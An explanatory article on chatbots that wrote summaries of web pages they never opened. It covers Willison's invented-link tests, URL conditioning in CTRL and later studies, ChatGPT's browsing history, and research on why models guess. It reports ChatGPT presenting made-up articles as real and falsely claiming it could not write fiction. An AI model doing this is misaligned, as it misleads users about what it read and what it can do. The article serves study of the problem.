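# Chatbots that summarized web pages they had never opened

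## Links, web access and what a chatbot without it receives

From late 2022 to 2024, many people pasted the address of a web page into ChatGPT, Bard or a similar chatbot and asked for a summary. Some chatbots that could not open the page wrote a summary anyway, and it often read like an account of a real article.

The software developer Simon Willison (2023) recorded a typical exchange in *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*. Shortly after OpenAI brought GPT-4 to ChatGPT in March 2023, Willison made up a link that looked like a 2021 article on the technology site Ars Technica and asked for a summary. GPT-4 replied with four sentences about an op-ed in which the singer Taylor Swift supposedly called for better science education in the United States and tied science literacy to climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence. GPT-4 had not requested the page from the web or received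 any content from it.

All that GPT-4 had received was a short request and a link.

### What a news link contains

A URL, or link, is the address a browser uses to find a web page. A chatbot that cannot open pages receives the URL only as text. That text can still be informative because news sites tend to build their URLs from readable parts. Willison invented another link in the style of the New York Times. Its parts are as follows.

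| Part | Text in the link | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | nytimes.com | The publisher, and so the likely tone and kind of story |
| Date | 2021/03/10 | The day of publication, and so which events the article could mention |
| Section | business | The angle: money, companies, customers |
| Slug | angry-fans-demand-nickelback-refunds | The subject, and probably most of the headline |

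The slug is the readable words in a URL, usually taken from the page's headline. Here it gives the people (fans of the rock band Nickelback), their mood and their demand. Anyone who has read a few stories about canceled concerts could draft the opening paragraph from those details. The domain matters too. Willison suggested trying the same slug under the domain of The Onion, a satirical newspaper, where the same words would suggest a joke.

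No part of the link contains the article. A reader could not learn from the link alone which concert had gone wrong, how many fans complained, how the band answered, whom the reporter interviewed or whether the article supported its headline. The link also does not prove that the page exists, since a made-up address can have the same form as a real one.

Many links are opaque, meaning their paths contain no descriptive words, only an identifier such as a video code. These links identify the site but give almost no information about the page's subject.

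### How a model continues a prompt

ChatGPT runs on language models, which write by predicting the next word. IBM's *What is ChatGPT?* explains that the software converts the user's text into numbers, and the model uses patterns from its training data to predict what comes next. It adds a word, or a piece of one, to the text and predicts again until the reply is complete. This process does not contact any website. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) likewise says that a language model on its own can only output text. That text may include an instruction to open a page, but another program has to carry it out.

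Conditioning is the effect of text already in the prompt on the probabilities of what the model writes next. For each possible next word, the model estimates

P(next word | request, link, reply so far),

which is the probability of that word given everything before it. The request "summarize this article" makes a summary likelier than a poem. The New York Times domain makes a sober news style likelier, and the slug does the same for sentences about Nickelback and refunds. The model's own words count as well. Once a reply has placed the concert in Toronto, later sentences will tend to fit Toronto, which is part of why an invented article can hang together so well.

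The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. For ChatGPT in early 2023, it was around September 2021, according to TechCrunch. A model cannot have learned the contents of a page that appeared after its cutoff, but it can still write about the page. The date in the link can affect whether it does. In Willison's experiment with invented links, ChatGPT refused to summarize one dated 2023 on the grounds that it concerned a future event, then summarized the same link when the year was changed to 2021.

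Why write a summary at all, when the model could reply that it has no article to work from? OpenAI's list of ChatGPT's limitations at launch offers some help. OpenAI (2022) warned that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and that it usually guessed what a user meant instead of asking. The company gave three reasons why wrong answers were hard to fix:

- Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers, had no source of truth to check them against.
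- Training for more caution made the model decline questions that it could answer correctly.
- Example answers written by people could mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, and the person writing the example may know something else.

The problem OpenAI described with example answers could also arise with links. A person who can open a page will write a real summary of it. A model trained on such summaries without the text of the pages may learn to respond to a link and a request with a summary, whether or not it has anything to summarize. This is an inference from OpenAI's general point, which was not about links, and OpenAI did not publish the examples that would confirm it.

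### Three origins of a summary

A chatbot can produce a summary of a web page in three ways. The page's text may be in the prompt, because the user pasted it or a browsing feature fetched it. The page may have been in the training data, so the model can reproduce some of it from memory. Or the model may have neither, and guess from the link, the wording of the request and what it learned about the subject in training.

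A language model can read only the text in its prompt. Memory is a weaker basis for a summary, because the model does not store its training pages as files it can look up, and what it retains of one article can get mixed up with others on the same subject. When a chatbot has not received a page's content and presents a guess as an account of that page, the summary is fabricated.

In practice, chatbots mix memory with guessing, and their replies give little sign of it. In another of Willison's examples, this time with a real page, ChatGPT was asked to list the processors on a Microsoft page and produced a list as if it had read the page. The page's slug was "windows-11-22h2-supported-intel-processors", and 22H2 is Microsoft's label for the Windows release of the second half of 2022, about a year after ChatGPT's cutoff. The model can hardly have remembered the page, but it could have learned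 about Windows 11 from 2021 material. GPT-4, given the same link, declined to list the processors but added that Windows 11 supported Intel's 8th to 11th generations as of its last update.

A list from ChatGPT could therefore have included many correct processors. Even if a user had looked up three or four and found them all correct, that would not have been good evidence that ChatGPT had opened the page. An invented link is a better test because there is no page that ChatGPT could have opened or that could have been in its training data.

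### When ChatGPT could open pages

Whether a chatbot could have read the page it summarized depends on which chatbot it was, the date and the user's plan. ChatGPT had no web access when it launched. OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT?* still states that the chatbot "is not connected to the internet" and has limited knowledge of events after 2021, although this stopped being true long ago.

Browsing, which lets a chatbot fetch web pages and pass their text to the model, arrived in stages. In the table below, the dates from March 2023 to May 2024 come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and the later ones from its *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024).

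| Date | Change | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT launches without browsing | Nobody |
| March 23, 2023 | Browsing begins as an alpha test | Some users and developers from a waitlist |
| May 12, 2023 | Browsing moves to beta | Plus subscribers, over the following week |
| July 3, 2023 | OpenAI disables browsing | Nobody |
| September 27, 2023 | Browsing returns in beta | Plus subscribers |
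| October 17, 2023 | Browsing leaves beta | Plus and Enterprise users |
| May 13, 2024 | The GPT-4o model begins to reach the free plan, with web access | Free users, gradually and up to a message limit |
| October 31, 2024 | ChatGPT search launches | Plus and Team users, and a waitlist |
| December 16, 2024 | Search expands | All logged-in users |
| February 5, 2025 | Search expands again | Everyone, with no account needed |

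Reporting from the time mostly agrees. The Independent described the May 2023 version as available only to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. The Reuters Institute's *ChatGPT is now online* reports that OpenAI tested browsing in May and announced its return on September 27. But Lazzaro (2023), in *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose*, dates the first release to June, possibly because browsing reached the mobile app on June 22, according to OpenAI's notes.

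OpenAI withdrew browsing in July because users who asked for the full text of a URL might receive it, even when the publisher kept that text behind a paywall. The withdrawal was unrelated to fabricated summaries. CMSWire's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT Bing web browser plugin* (2023) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it wanted "to do right by content owners." For the next twelve weeks ChatGPT had no browsing feature of its own, though Lazzaro notes that people could still reach current web content through third-party extensions or through Microsoft's Bing Chat, which, like Google's Bard, had its own web access.

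These dates show when web access became possible, but many people went without it for much longer. Users of the free plan waited almost eighteen months. In September 2023, subscribers had to enable browsing in their settings and then pick "Browse with Bing" from the GPT-4 menu. OpenAI dropped the settings step in October but kept the menu, so a subscriber who pasted a link into an ordinary GPT-4 chat that month was still using a model without web access.

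In 2024, a free ChatGPT account could apparently have web access and lose it later the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* lists answers from the web among the features available "when using GPT‑4o". Once users reached their message limit, ChatGPT switched them automatically to the older GPT-3.5, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces new free model GPT-4o and ChatGPT for desktop* describes as text-only. So when someone reports that "ChatGPT" summarized a link in 2023 or 2024, the date alone is often not enough to tell whether it could have opened the page.

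### Signs of browsing on the screen

The browsing steps shown on screen are better evidence. In ChatGPT's 2023 browsing mode, the model wrote instructions to search or open a link, and a separate service carried them out and returned the text of the page. The interface displayed these steps as they happened. According to a CMSWire guide, users could see the search terms, the links ChatGPT clicked, and notices that it was reading a page or that a site had blocked it. From May 24, 2023, they could also click on the queries.

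Willison tried the alpha version of ChatGPT's browsing feature on a post from his own blog. The message "Finished Browsing" appeared above the summary, with a note that ChatGPT had clicked on the article. OpenAI designed the feature to obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone, and a blocked page could produce a "click failed" message. In ChatGPT search, the 2024 successor, users could open a list of references by clicking a Sources button under the answer.

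Plain ChatGPT showed only its reply, so a fabricated summary looked the same on screen as a summary of text that the user had pasted in. Someone who had never seen browsing mode would not have noticed that anything was missing. When given the Ars Technica link, GPT-4 did not point out that it lacked the information it needed. OpenAI's plugin announcement describes the chatbot before browsing more favorably, with the example of a question about the latest Oscars, to which the model would previously have "politely" replied that its training data did not include enough information. That kind of reply may have been common for questions about recent events.

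The browsing notices were useful because they came from the software around the model, which recorded requests to websites. A sentence in the reply such as "I have read the article" is much weaker evidence, since the model can write it even if no request was made.

Even a genuine notice did not guarantee a good summary. After browsing returned in autumn 2023, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new browsing feature is worse than search engines* reported that ChatGPT would give summaries of at most 100 words and could not use pages from sites that blocked its crawler, including the New York Times. The reviewer also asked ChatGPT how long Hurricane Walaka had stayed at peak intensity, according to the storm's Wikipedia article. ChatGPT answered that the article did not include this information, although it gave the figure as six hours.

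## Writing articles from invented links: the CTRL model of 2019

Three years before ChatGPT, researchers at the software company Salesforce built CTRL, a language model that could write an article from a link (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019). The model had 1.63 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and no web access. Given an invented CNN link and no other instruction, it wrote a news report to go with the link.

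Keskar and colleagues intended CTRL to write articles from invented links. They wanted to give people more control over what a language model writes, and they suggested imitating real URLs to get new text on a chosen subject. The same behavior was a fault when someone pasted a link into ChatGPT to find out what was on a page. CTRL helps explain that fault because the researchers published how they used URLs in training.

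### How CTRL learned to use links

The researchers put a label, called a control code, before the texts in CTRL's training data. Amazon reviews had the code "Reviews", and stories from a horror forum on Reddit had the code "Horror". After training, the user picked the code. Given the opening "A knife" and the Horror code, CTRL wrote a scene with a scream and a spider. With the Reviews code, it wrote a four-star review from a buyer whose husband cut meat with the knives.

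CTRL was trained on a large collection of web pages called OpenWebText, in which the code directly before each page was the word "Links" followed by the page's URL. The rest of CTRL's 140 gigabytes of training text, including a separate collection of news articles, had other codes.

CTRL writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The probability of a whole text is

p(x | c) = ∏ p(x_i | x_<i, c), for i from 1 to n.

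Here x is a text of n words, x_i is the word in position i, x_<i is all the words before it, and c is the control code. The symbol ∏ means multiplying the probabilities of all n words. If c is a URL, the probability of the first word given the link is multiplied by the probability of the second word given the link and the first word, and so on to the end of the article. ChatGPT's next-word probabilities have the same form and also depend on the user's request.

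For each word, training gives the model a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it had assigned to the word that came next. If that word is "Nickelback" and the model gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is about 6.9. If "nickelback" in the URL raises the probability to one half, the penalty falls to about 0.7. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce these penalties, so the model learns to use whatever in a URL helps predict the page. The model's probabilities do not depend on whether the URL leads anywhere, so an invented URL in a familiar form affects them just as a real one does.

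Fan, Hashemi and colleagues later measured how much the words in the path of a URL help. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), they trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with different parts of the URL in front of each page. When they used only the part after the domain, where a slug would be, the training penalty fell nearly as fast as with the full URL. They attributed this to copying, since that part of the URL often briefly summarizes the page and the model can repeat its words. The domain usually indicates the page's format and quality instead. On nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, models trained with the full URL averaged 47.7, against 47.2 for the domain alone, 46.9 for the part after it and 46.7 for ordinary training. These differences are small, but they suggest that the two parts of the URL complement each other.

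### Seven invented links

Keskar and colleagues printed CTRL's output for seven links, none of which led to a page. The table splits each link into its parts.

| Site and section | Date in link | Slug | What CTRL wrote about |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 2007/09/20 | us-president-meets-british-pm | George W. Bush meeting Tony Blair in London |
| CNN | 2014/09/20 | us-president-meets-british-pm | Barack Obama meeting David Cameron |
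| CNN | 2018/09/20 | us-president-meets-british-pm | Donald Trump and Theresa May meeting "for first time" |
| CNN | 09/20/2018 | star-spotted | Astronomers finding a rare object in space |
| ETOnline | 09/20/2018 | star-spotted | The actor Winona Ryder out with friends in Manhattan |
| CNN, style | 09/20/2018 | george-clooney-interview | George Clooney on his plans as an actor |
| CNN, politics | 09/20/2018 | george-clooney-interview | George Clooney on the Trump administration |

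The first three links differ only in the year. The slug mentions a president and a prime minister but names neither, so CTRL had to draw the names from what it had learned about each period. The year also seems to have changed the layout. The 2007 report opens with "LONDON, England (CNN)", like a wire story, while the 2014 and 2018 texts begin with the labels of a video player. CNN's own pages had probably changed in the same way between those years.

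The slug in the "star-spotted" pair is ambiguous, and CTRL interpreted it according to the site. For a general news site, it wrote about an astronomical discovery. For ETOnline, the site of the television program *Entertainment Tonight*, it wrote about a celebrity sighting, with an "exclusive" label and an anonymous source. For the two Clooney links, one word in the path, "style" or "politics", was enough to change the subject of the interview.

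CTRL also added many details that had no basis in the links. The 2007 report says that Bush and Blair talked for about an hour at 10 Downing Street and that Bush was due to see Vladimir Putin on Wednesday, and it quotes Blair on bringing peace to Iraq. Two of the 2018 texts include a publication time, and both give 10:51 a.m., apparently because CTRL defaulted to that time when this kind of news page needed one.

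Keskar and colleagues did not report how often an invented link gave a result as good as these, so the seven examples show what CTRL could do but not how reliably. Still, when the links in a pair differ in one part and the texts differ to match, that part is a likely cause, although some of the variation could come from chance in how the model generates text.

### Checking the articles against history

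The 2007 article has the wrong prime minister. Blair left office on June 27, 2007, and Gordon Brown held the post that September. The mistake is understandable for a model that works from probabilities, because news text from the Bush years would mention Blair far more often than Brown. Bush was in office with Blair for nearly six and a half years and with Brown for about nineteen months. The date in the link was precise enough to rule Blair out, but CTRL seems to have used it only to find the right period.

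Once Blair's name was in the first sentence, it became part of x_<i, the preceding text from which the model predicted each new token, so the model attributed the statement to Blair's office and the quotation to Blair. The article is internally consistent, and a reader who did not remember the date of the handover would have no reason to doubt it.

The 2018 text names the right two leaders, but its headline is false because Trump and May first met at the White House in January 2017, about twenty months before the date in the link. CTRL also wrote that people in the UK had criticized Trump "over his decision to leave the European Union", which was Britain's decision. Trump, May and the European Union often appeared together in the news of the time, and CTRL put them in one sentence with the wrong relation between them.

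Some details in the other texts are wrong in ways that only a knowledgeable reader would catch:

- The astronomy article names a real supernova, SN 2014J, but credits its discovery to NASA's Spitzer Space Telescope. A group at University College London found it with a small telescope on the ground.
- The ETOnline article attributes its scoop to E! News, a competitor.
- A photo caption in one of the Clooney interviews connects him with *Ocean's 8*, a film in which he does not act.

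The 2014 text is the most accurate. Obama and Cameron were both in office, and they had met earlier that month at a NATO summit in Wales. But CTRL had no article about a meeting on September 20. It named the two men because they were the likeliest pair for that year, and the same kind of guess produced Blair in 2007. A reader could not tell from the writing which guess had worked.

Keskar and colleagues were clear about this limit. CTRL can also run in reverse and estimate which source a given sentence most resembles, using

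p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c).

A source ranks high if the model assigns the sentence a high probability under that source's code. For the sentence "Global warming is a lie." the top match was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. Without the final period, the top match was a forum for simple explanations. The researchers warned against treating these rankings as a measure of truth, since the model learns which statements go with which sources but does not distinguish true statements from false ones.

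*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model similar to CTRL that wrote whole news articles from a domain, a date and a headline, the same information that a good news link contains. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, human raters found its versions more trustworthy than the originals, at 2.42 against 2.19 on a three-point scale.

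### The MeCo study and a made-up quiz site

CTRL and Grover were trained to follow such labels. ChatGPT may not have been, so it matters whether a link also steers a model with ordinary training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of model directly.

The MeCo method places the domain of each web page, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the page's text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain text, so that the model also works without a domain. The main purpose was to save training data. On ten multiple-choice tests, a MeCo model of 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. The ordinary model needed 50% more text to reach 56.7.

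The researchers then put a made-up domain in front of the test questions, such as factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions. They chose one domain for each test without trying several to see which worked best. The MeCo model's average rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The ordinary model's average rose from 55.7 to 55.8, with small gains on some tests and small losses on others. Repeating the last part of the ordinary training with different data changed the average by about as much, so the 0.1-point rise is no evidence of an effect.

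Another comparison used two real domains and only the MeCo model. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no domain, 60.9% with factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% with boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The questions and the model were the same, so the 7.3-point gap between the two sites shows that the domain changed how much of the model's knowledge appeared in its answers.

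The tests behind the 0.1-point result measured which of several given answers a model preferred, so links may affect ordinary models more than that result suggests. A made-up quiz site contains no information about the answer to a science question, whereas a slug often contains the subject of the article that a chatbot is about to invent. The tests also did not measure tone or subject matter, where CTRL's links had their clearest effects.

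In free writing, the ordinary model did respond to a web address. Gao and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short texts, with and without en.wikipedia.org in front, and scored them with software that detects toxic language. The Wikipedia domain lowered average toxicity for both models, though more for the MeCo model. So a model can learn the connection between a web address and a way of writing even when nobody has placed addresses before its training texts.

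### Other evidence on ordinary models

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that putting a web address before a prompt had mixed effects on an ordinary model. They gave the model the openings of 50 passages on history and 50 on health, and had GPT-4o grade the continuations from 1 to 10. The history score rose from 4.88 to 5.60 when the prompt began with the address of the encyclopedia Britannica, but the health score fell from 7.98 to 7.79 when it began with the address of a medical news site. They also failed to reproduce MeCo's gains, possibly because they used different data and tests.

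They got their most striking examples by amplifying the URL's influence in a model that had seen full URLs in training. They asked it to continue the words "Paris is known for". With the medical site's address, the output described the city's strong record in medicine and listed the discoveries of HIV, insulin and X-rays. Researchers in Paris did identify HIV, but insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg. With Reddit's address, the output was chatty and described a community of actors who perform scenes from French films.

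One possible reason why ordinary models respond at all is that they have to work out what kind of text they are continuing. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simplified formula for a model whose training data mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit:

p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far).

The formula sums over the two sources. In effect, the model estimates how likely each source is and blends the words typical of each. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can push the estimate toward Reddit, and the model then continues in that style. A New York Times link in a prompt should work similarly, by making a news article the more likely source, although the formula's example does not involve links.

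Size seems to matter too. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles, some preceded by their source URL, country and continent and others with the text alone. They then asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, and measured how often a model's preferences shifted correctly when the prompt named a different country.

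| Model size | Trained on text alone | Trained with URL, country and continent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Special training helped a little at both sizes, but tripling the model's size helped much more. The models behind ChatGPT were probably larger than any of these and may have been even better at using such cues. But the prompts in this test contained the plain names of countries and continents, which may be easier for a model to use than a link.

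Evidence also suggests that language models learn which links go with which content. In *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed models a few questions paired with URLs, then asked for a URL to match a new question. Nearly 90% of the pages at those URLs contained the correct answer, although the models had no explicit training for this task. A chatbot that fabricates a summary works in the opposite direction, from a link to a subject. But web text often mentions a link beside a description of the page, so a model could plausibly learn the association in both directions.

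### What carries over to ChatGPT

CTRL shows that a model needs only a link to produce a specific and well-formed article. The model fills in the details that the link doesn't determine with whatever is likely in articles of that kind. This process doesn't require an intention to deceive, or even a mistake about whether the page exists. ChatGPT also wrote word by word, so the same process could have produced its fabricated summaries.

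The comparison with ChatGPT is weaker on how strongly a link steers the text, because CTRL's training put each URL directly before its page. A ChatGPT user put the link inside a request for a summary, and the request also shaped the reply. The MeCo results are even less comparable, because that study's main experiments used domains and so provide little evidence about slugs.

In one variant, Gao and colleagues replaced every domain in training with a random string of characters, and the average score stayed at 56.7. The model apparently benefited from knowing which pages came from the same site, even without readable names. With invented links, however, readable ones should lead to better guesses than opaque ones, partly because a new slug made of ordinary words still has a meaning, while a random string the model has never seen cannot point to any group of pages.

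None of these studies examined whether OpenAI put URLs before the pages in its own training data, and the question remains open. Some developers of large models do something similar. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for example, describes a model whose training texts began with their content type, language, domain and source.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues trained small models on artificial languages, with labels before some of the texts to show which grammar rules had produced them. The labels improved the models' predictions only when the researchers also supplied them after training. Given only the first five symbols of a sequence and no label, models trained with the most detailed labels never completed the sequence correctly, while models trained without labels did so 81% of the time. If ChatGPT had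 learned to rely on URLs in this way, a pasted link would have influenced it more than links influenced the ordinary models in these studies.

CTRL's behavior also does not explain why ChatGPT sometimes declined to summarize a link. CTRL was not trained to hold a conversation or turn down a request, and continued any text it received. Whether ChatGPT wrote a summary could depend on the year in the link, as it did in Willison's experiment.

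## Simon Willison's test with four invented links

ChatGPT sometimes refused links, which CTRL could not do. On March 10, 2023, Willison published a test using four invented links. ChatGPT, which had no web access at the time, declined three and wrote a detailed summary for the fourth.

Willison wanted to show that a convincing reply did not mean the chatbot had opened the page. His links imitated URLs from the science section of Ars Technica, and each had a slug about Taylor Swift. He put "Summarize this article" in front of each one.

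| Date in link | Slug | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/03 | Taylor-Swift-is-secretly-a-panda | Declined, calling the article "entirely fictional" |
| 2023/03 | Taylor-Swift-discovers-new-breed-of-panda | Declined, calling the article "fictitious" |
| 2023/03 | Taylor-Swift-argues-for-science-education | Declined, because the article was "from the future" |
| 2021/03 | Taylor-Swift-argues-for-science-education | Summarized the article in four sentences |

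### What ChatGPT wrote about each link

In reply to the link about Swift secretly being a panda, ChatGPT wrote that it worked from real information and could not generate fictional content. That was untrue, because ChatGPT wrote stories on request and its summary for the 2021 link was also made up.

For the link about a new breed of panda, ChatGPT called Ars Technica a reputable outlet that does not publish fake news. It suggested that the user might have clicked on a satirical article made to look real, although no article existed at that address. It then asked for a different article, which implied that another link might work.

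The slug about science education was believable, and this time ChatGPT objected to the date. It described the link as a hypothetical article about an event in March 2023 that had not happened yet, although Willison published the test that month. ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, so any mention of March 2023 in it would have referred to the future, which may explain the mistake.

Willison then changed only the year in the link, to 2021. ChatGPT described a report about a tweet marking the National Science Teaching Association's conference, in which Swift supported science education and thanked science teachers. It added that Swift had backed the March for Science in 2017 and criticized politicians who denied climate change. The article supposedly ended with the benefits of celebrity endorsements for science education.

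The association and the march are both real, so a user who looked them up would have been somewhat reassured. But the link contained only Swift's name, the subject and that she was arguing for it. ChatGPT supplied the tweet, the conference and everything else. A different year had changed which politicians appeared in CTRL's articles, and in Willison's test it apparently determined whether ChatGPT refused or wrote a summary.

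It is less clear why ChatGPT declined the panda links. Willison attributed those refusals to the content of the links, as ChatGPT did in its replies. But both links also had the 2023 date that ChatGPT objected to in the science-education link, though neither panda reply mentioned it. A panda link dated 2021 would have helped separate the two possible causes, but Willison did not report trying one. ChatGPT's explanations can't establish the cause, because they are predicted text like the rest of its replies.

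### Why the refusals looked like checks

After ChatGPT declined the two panda links, Willison had "a moment of doubt" and wondered whether OpenAI had given it the ability to open pages after all. He had used ChatGPT since its launch and was running the experiment to show that it couldn't open them.

His doubt was reasonable. A chatbot that opens pages should decline an invented link, because it will find nothing there. The effect of a refusal on someone's belief can be written as

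new odds = old odds × P(refusal | opens pages) / P(refusal | does not open pages),

where the odds compare the possibility that the chatbot opens pages with the possibility that it doesn't. Suppose someone thinks that a chatbot with web access would decline every invented link, and that one without it would decline only one in five. One refusal then makes web access five times as likely relative to the alternative. Two refusals make it 25 times as likely, if they are independent.

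These numbers are only an illustration, but they show where the reasoning goes wrong. A chatbot without web access can refuse far more than one in five absurd links, because the link's text is itself absurd. A refusal is then almost no evidence of whether the chatbot opened the page.

The summary of the 2021 link was much stronger evidence. A chatbot that tried to open the page would have received an error, and it should almost never respond to an error with a detailed account of a tweet. If Willison had stopped after the panda links, he would have had two results that favored the wrong conclusion.

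The wording of the refusals was a clue that ChatGPT had not opened the links. When a browser requests a page that doesn't exist, the website normally returns a 404 ("not found") error. ChatGPT mentioned no error or missing page in its three refusals. It objected to the subject or the date, both of which were readable in the link.

Most users would not have known to look for this. Someone who received summaries for sensible links and then a refusal for a silly one would have seen the same pattern that real web access produces. Willison called this "an enormous usability flaw" and wrote that experienced users could fall for it too, as he nearly had.

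### Four versions of one message

If Willison had sent all four links in one conversation, one refusal could have made the next more likely.

This probably did not happen. Willison's record of the test has a marker beside each prompt, from "< 1/4 >" to "< 4/4 >", and ChatGPT used such markers for edited messages. Someone explains in the OpenAI user forum thread *Updating a part of a chat, deletes all that was coming after* that editing a message starts a new path in the conversation and leaves a "<2/2>" toggle for returning to the old one. In 2023, users in another thread, *ChatGPT's first message Edit button and edited conversation gone (restored Sept 13)*, complained that they had lost a similar toggle beside their first messages.

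So Willison seems to have written one message and edited it three times. If so, ChatGPT received each link without the other links or its replies to them, and the panda refusals could not have affected what it wrote about science education. The evidence is indirect because Willison did not describe this part of his procedure. The total of four also suggests that he sent each link only once in that conversation, although he could have asked ChatGPT to regenerate a reply.

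### A Google Doc and a list of processors

Willison also pasted a link to a real Google Doc that anyone with the link could view. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the document and asked him for the text or "a publicly accessible link".

Half of this advice was sound, because ChatGPT could summarize pasted text. But the document already had a publicly accessible link, and no other link would have helped. A user who followed the advice might have wasted time on the sharing settings or, worse, found another link with a descriptive slug and received a fabricated summary.

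Google Docs links don't indicate what a document is about, so ChatGPT had little to build a summary from, which may be why it declined. Its training data probably included many messages from people who could not open a shared document and asked for a better link, which would explain the wording of its refusal.

GPT-4 handled the link to Microsoft's list of processors better than the earlier version of ChatGPT. It declined to list the processors, explained that it could not access live websites and recommended visiting Microsoft's site. This reply let a user know that the details it did give came from memory.

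Yet GPT-4 gave no such warning about the 2021 link on science education, which it summarized as an op-ed. It summarized this nonexistent op-ed but declined to summarize the real Microsoft page, the opposite of what a chatbot would have done if it had checked whether the pages existed.

GPT-4's summary also contradicts the one from the earlier version of ChatGPT. One describes an opinion piece that Swift wrote for Ars Technica, and the other describes a news report about her tweet. Both fit the slug, and a user who saw only one would have had little reason to doubt it.

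GPT-4's replies may have differed because of the requests as well as the links, since Willison asked for a list in one case and a summary in the other. The form of a request can strongly affect whether a model invents an answer. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models questions that they could not answer from their input, such as what people had replied to a post when the replies were missing. In free text, GPT-5.5 pointed out the missing data 98% of the time. When it had to fill in a field for the sentiment of the replies, it invented an answer in all 40 trials. "Summarize this article" is a looser request than a required field, but it still presupposes that there is an article to summarize.

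### The limits of one try per link

Willison wrote that he had "not been able to spot a pattern" in when GPT-4 declined. He probably tried too few prompts to find a reliable one. ChatGPT generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one try and a summary on the next.

This matters most for the change of year. If ChatGPT declined half of all such requests regardless of the date, sending the 2023 link once and then the 2021 link once would still produce a refusal followed by a summary a quarter of the time. ChatGPT mentioned the date in its refusal, which makes it more likely that the year had a real effect, but only repeated tries could have measured that effect.

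In a later study, *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers measured how often 57 models made up answers about 200 invented species of microbe. They told the models they could answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models still made up an answer in 33.6% of 11,399 attempts. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%, so a few replies from one model would have been a poor guide to the others.

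Willison's test cannot show how often ChatGPT gave ordinary users fabricated summaries, but one summary of an invented article was enough to support his main claim.

### Training and tests that reward guessing

Two groups of researchers published work in 2025 that is relevant to why a model would decline one link and answer another. Neither group tested links, so applying their findings to Willison's prompts is an inference.

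Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because of how developers train and score them. They showed that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, leads to false statements even if the collection contains no errors.

The argument compares writing with a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given text is valid. Half of the examples in this task are valid texts and half are plausible errors. A language model can do the task by labeling a text as valid if it assigns that text a high enough probability. The researchers proved that

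err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of examples it misjudges. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and plausible errors. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data and is usually small after pretraining.

When nothing in the training data separates the truth from plausible alternatives, the model misjudges close to half of the examples. If the alternatives also far outnumber the valid texts, the formula gives an error rate close to 100%. Kalai and colleagues used the example of birthdays, which can't be inferred from a pattern. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

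The details of an article that a model has never seen are similar. The model can use the slug to narrow down the subject, but not to determine whether Swift wrote a tweet or an op-ed. The formula therefore helps explain why a model that answers will probably get such details wrong. It does not imply that the model has to answer, and later training can teach it to decline.

Kalai and colleagues argued that common tests discourage models from declining to answer. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use such scores to compare and choose models, which favors models that guess.

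The researchers proposed telling the model in each question how much a wrong answer costs. If the cost is t/(1 − t) points, the average score for a guess is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t set at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and guessing helps only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A detailed summary of an unopened page would almost never meet that standard.

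*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, includes an experiment with four leading models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and declined to answer if it judged that the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also removed some correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a reason to reject the method. A similar comparison might have caught some fabricated summaries, since a model that invents an article twice may well invent two different ones.

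This explanation fits ChatGPT's willingness to summarize the 2021 link, but it does little to explain the three refusals. A model that learned only from tests that always favor guessing would guess about the panda links too. Kalai and colleagues acknowledged that other parts of training reduce made-up answers, and those parts presumably produced the refusals. Their work does not show what makes a model that has learned both habits guess or refuse for a particular link. They also studied questions with answers that a grader can mark, and did not examine whether OpenAI scored ChatGPT on requests to summarize links.

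### The "can't answer" features in Claude

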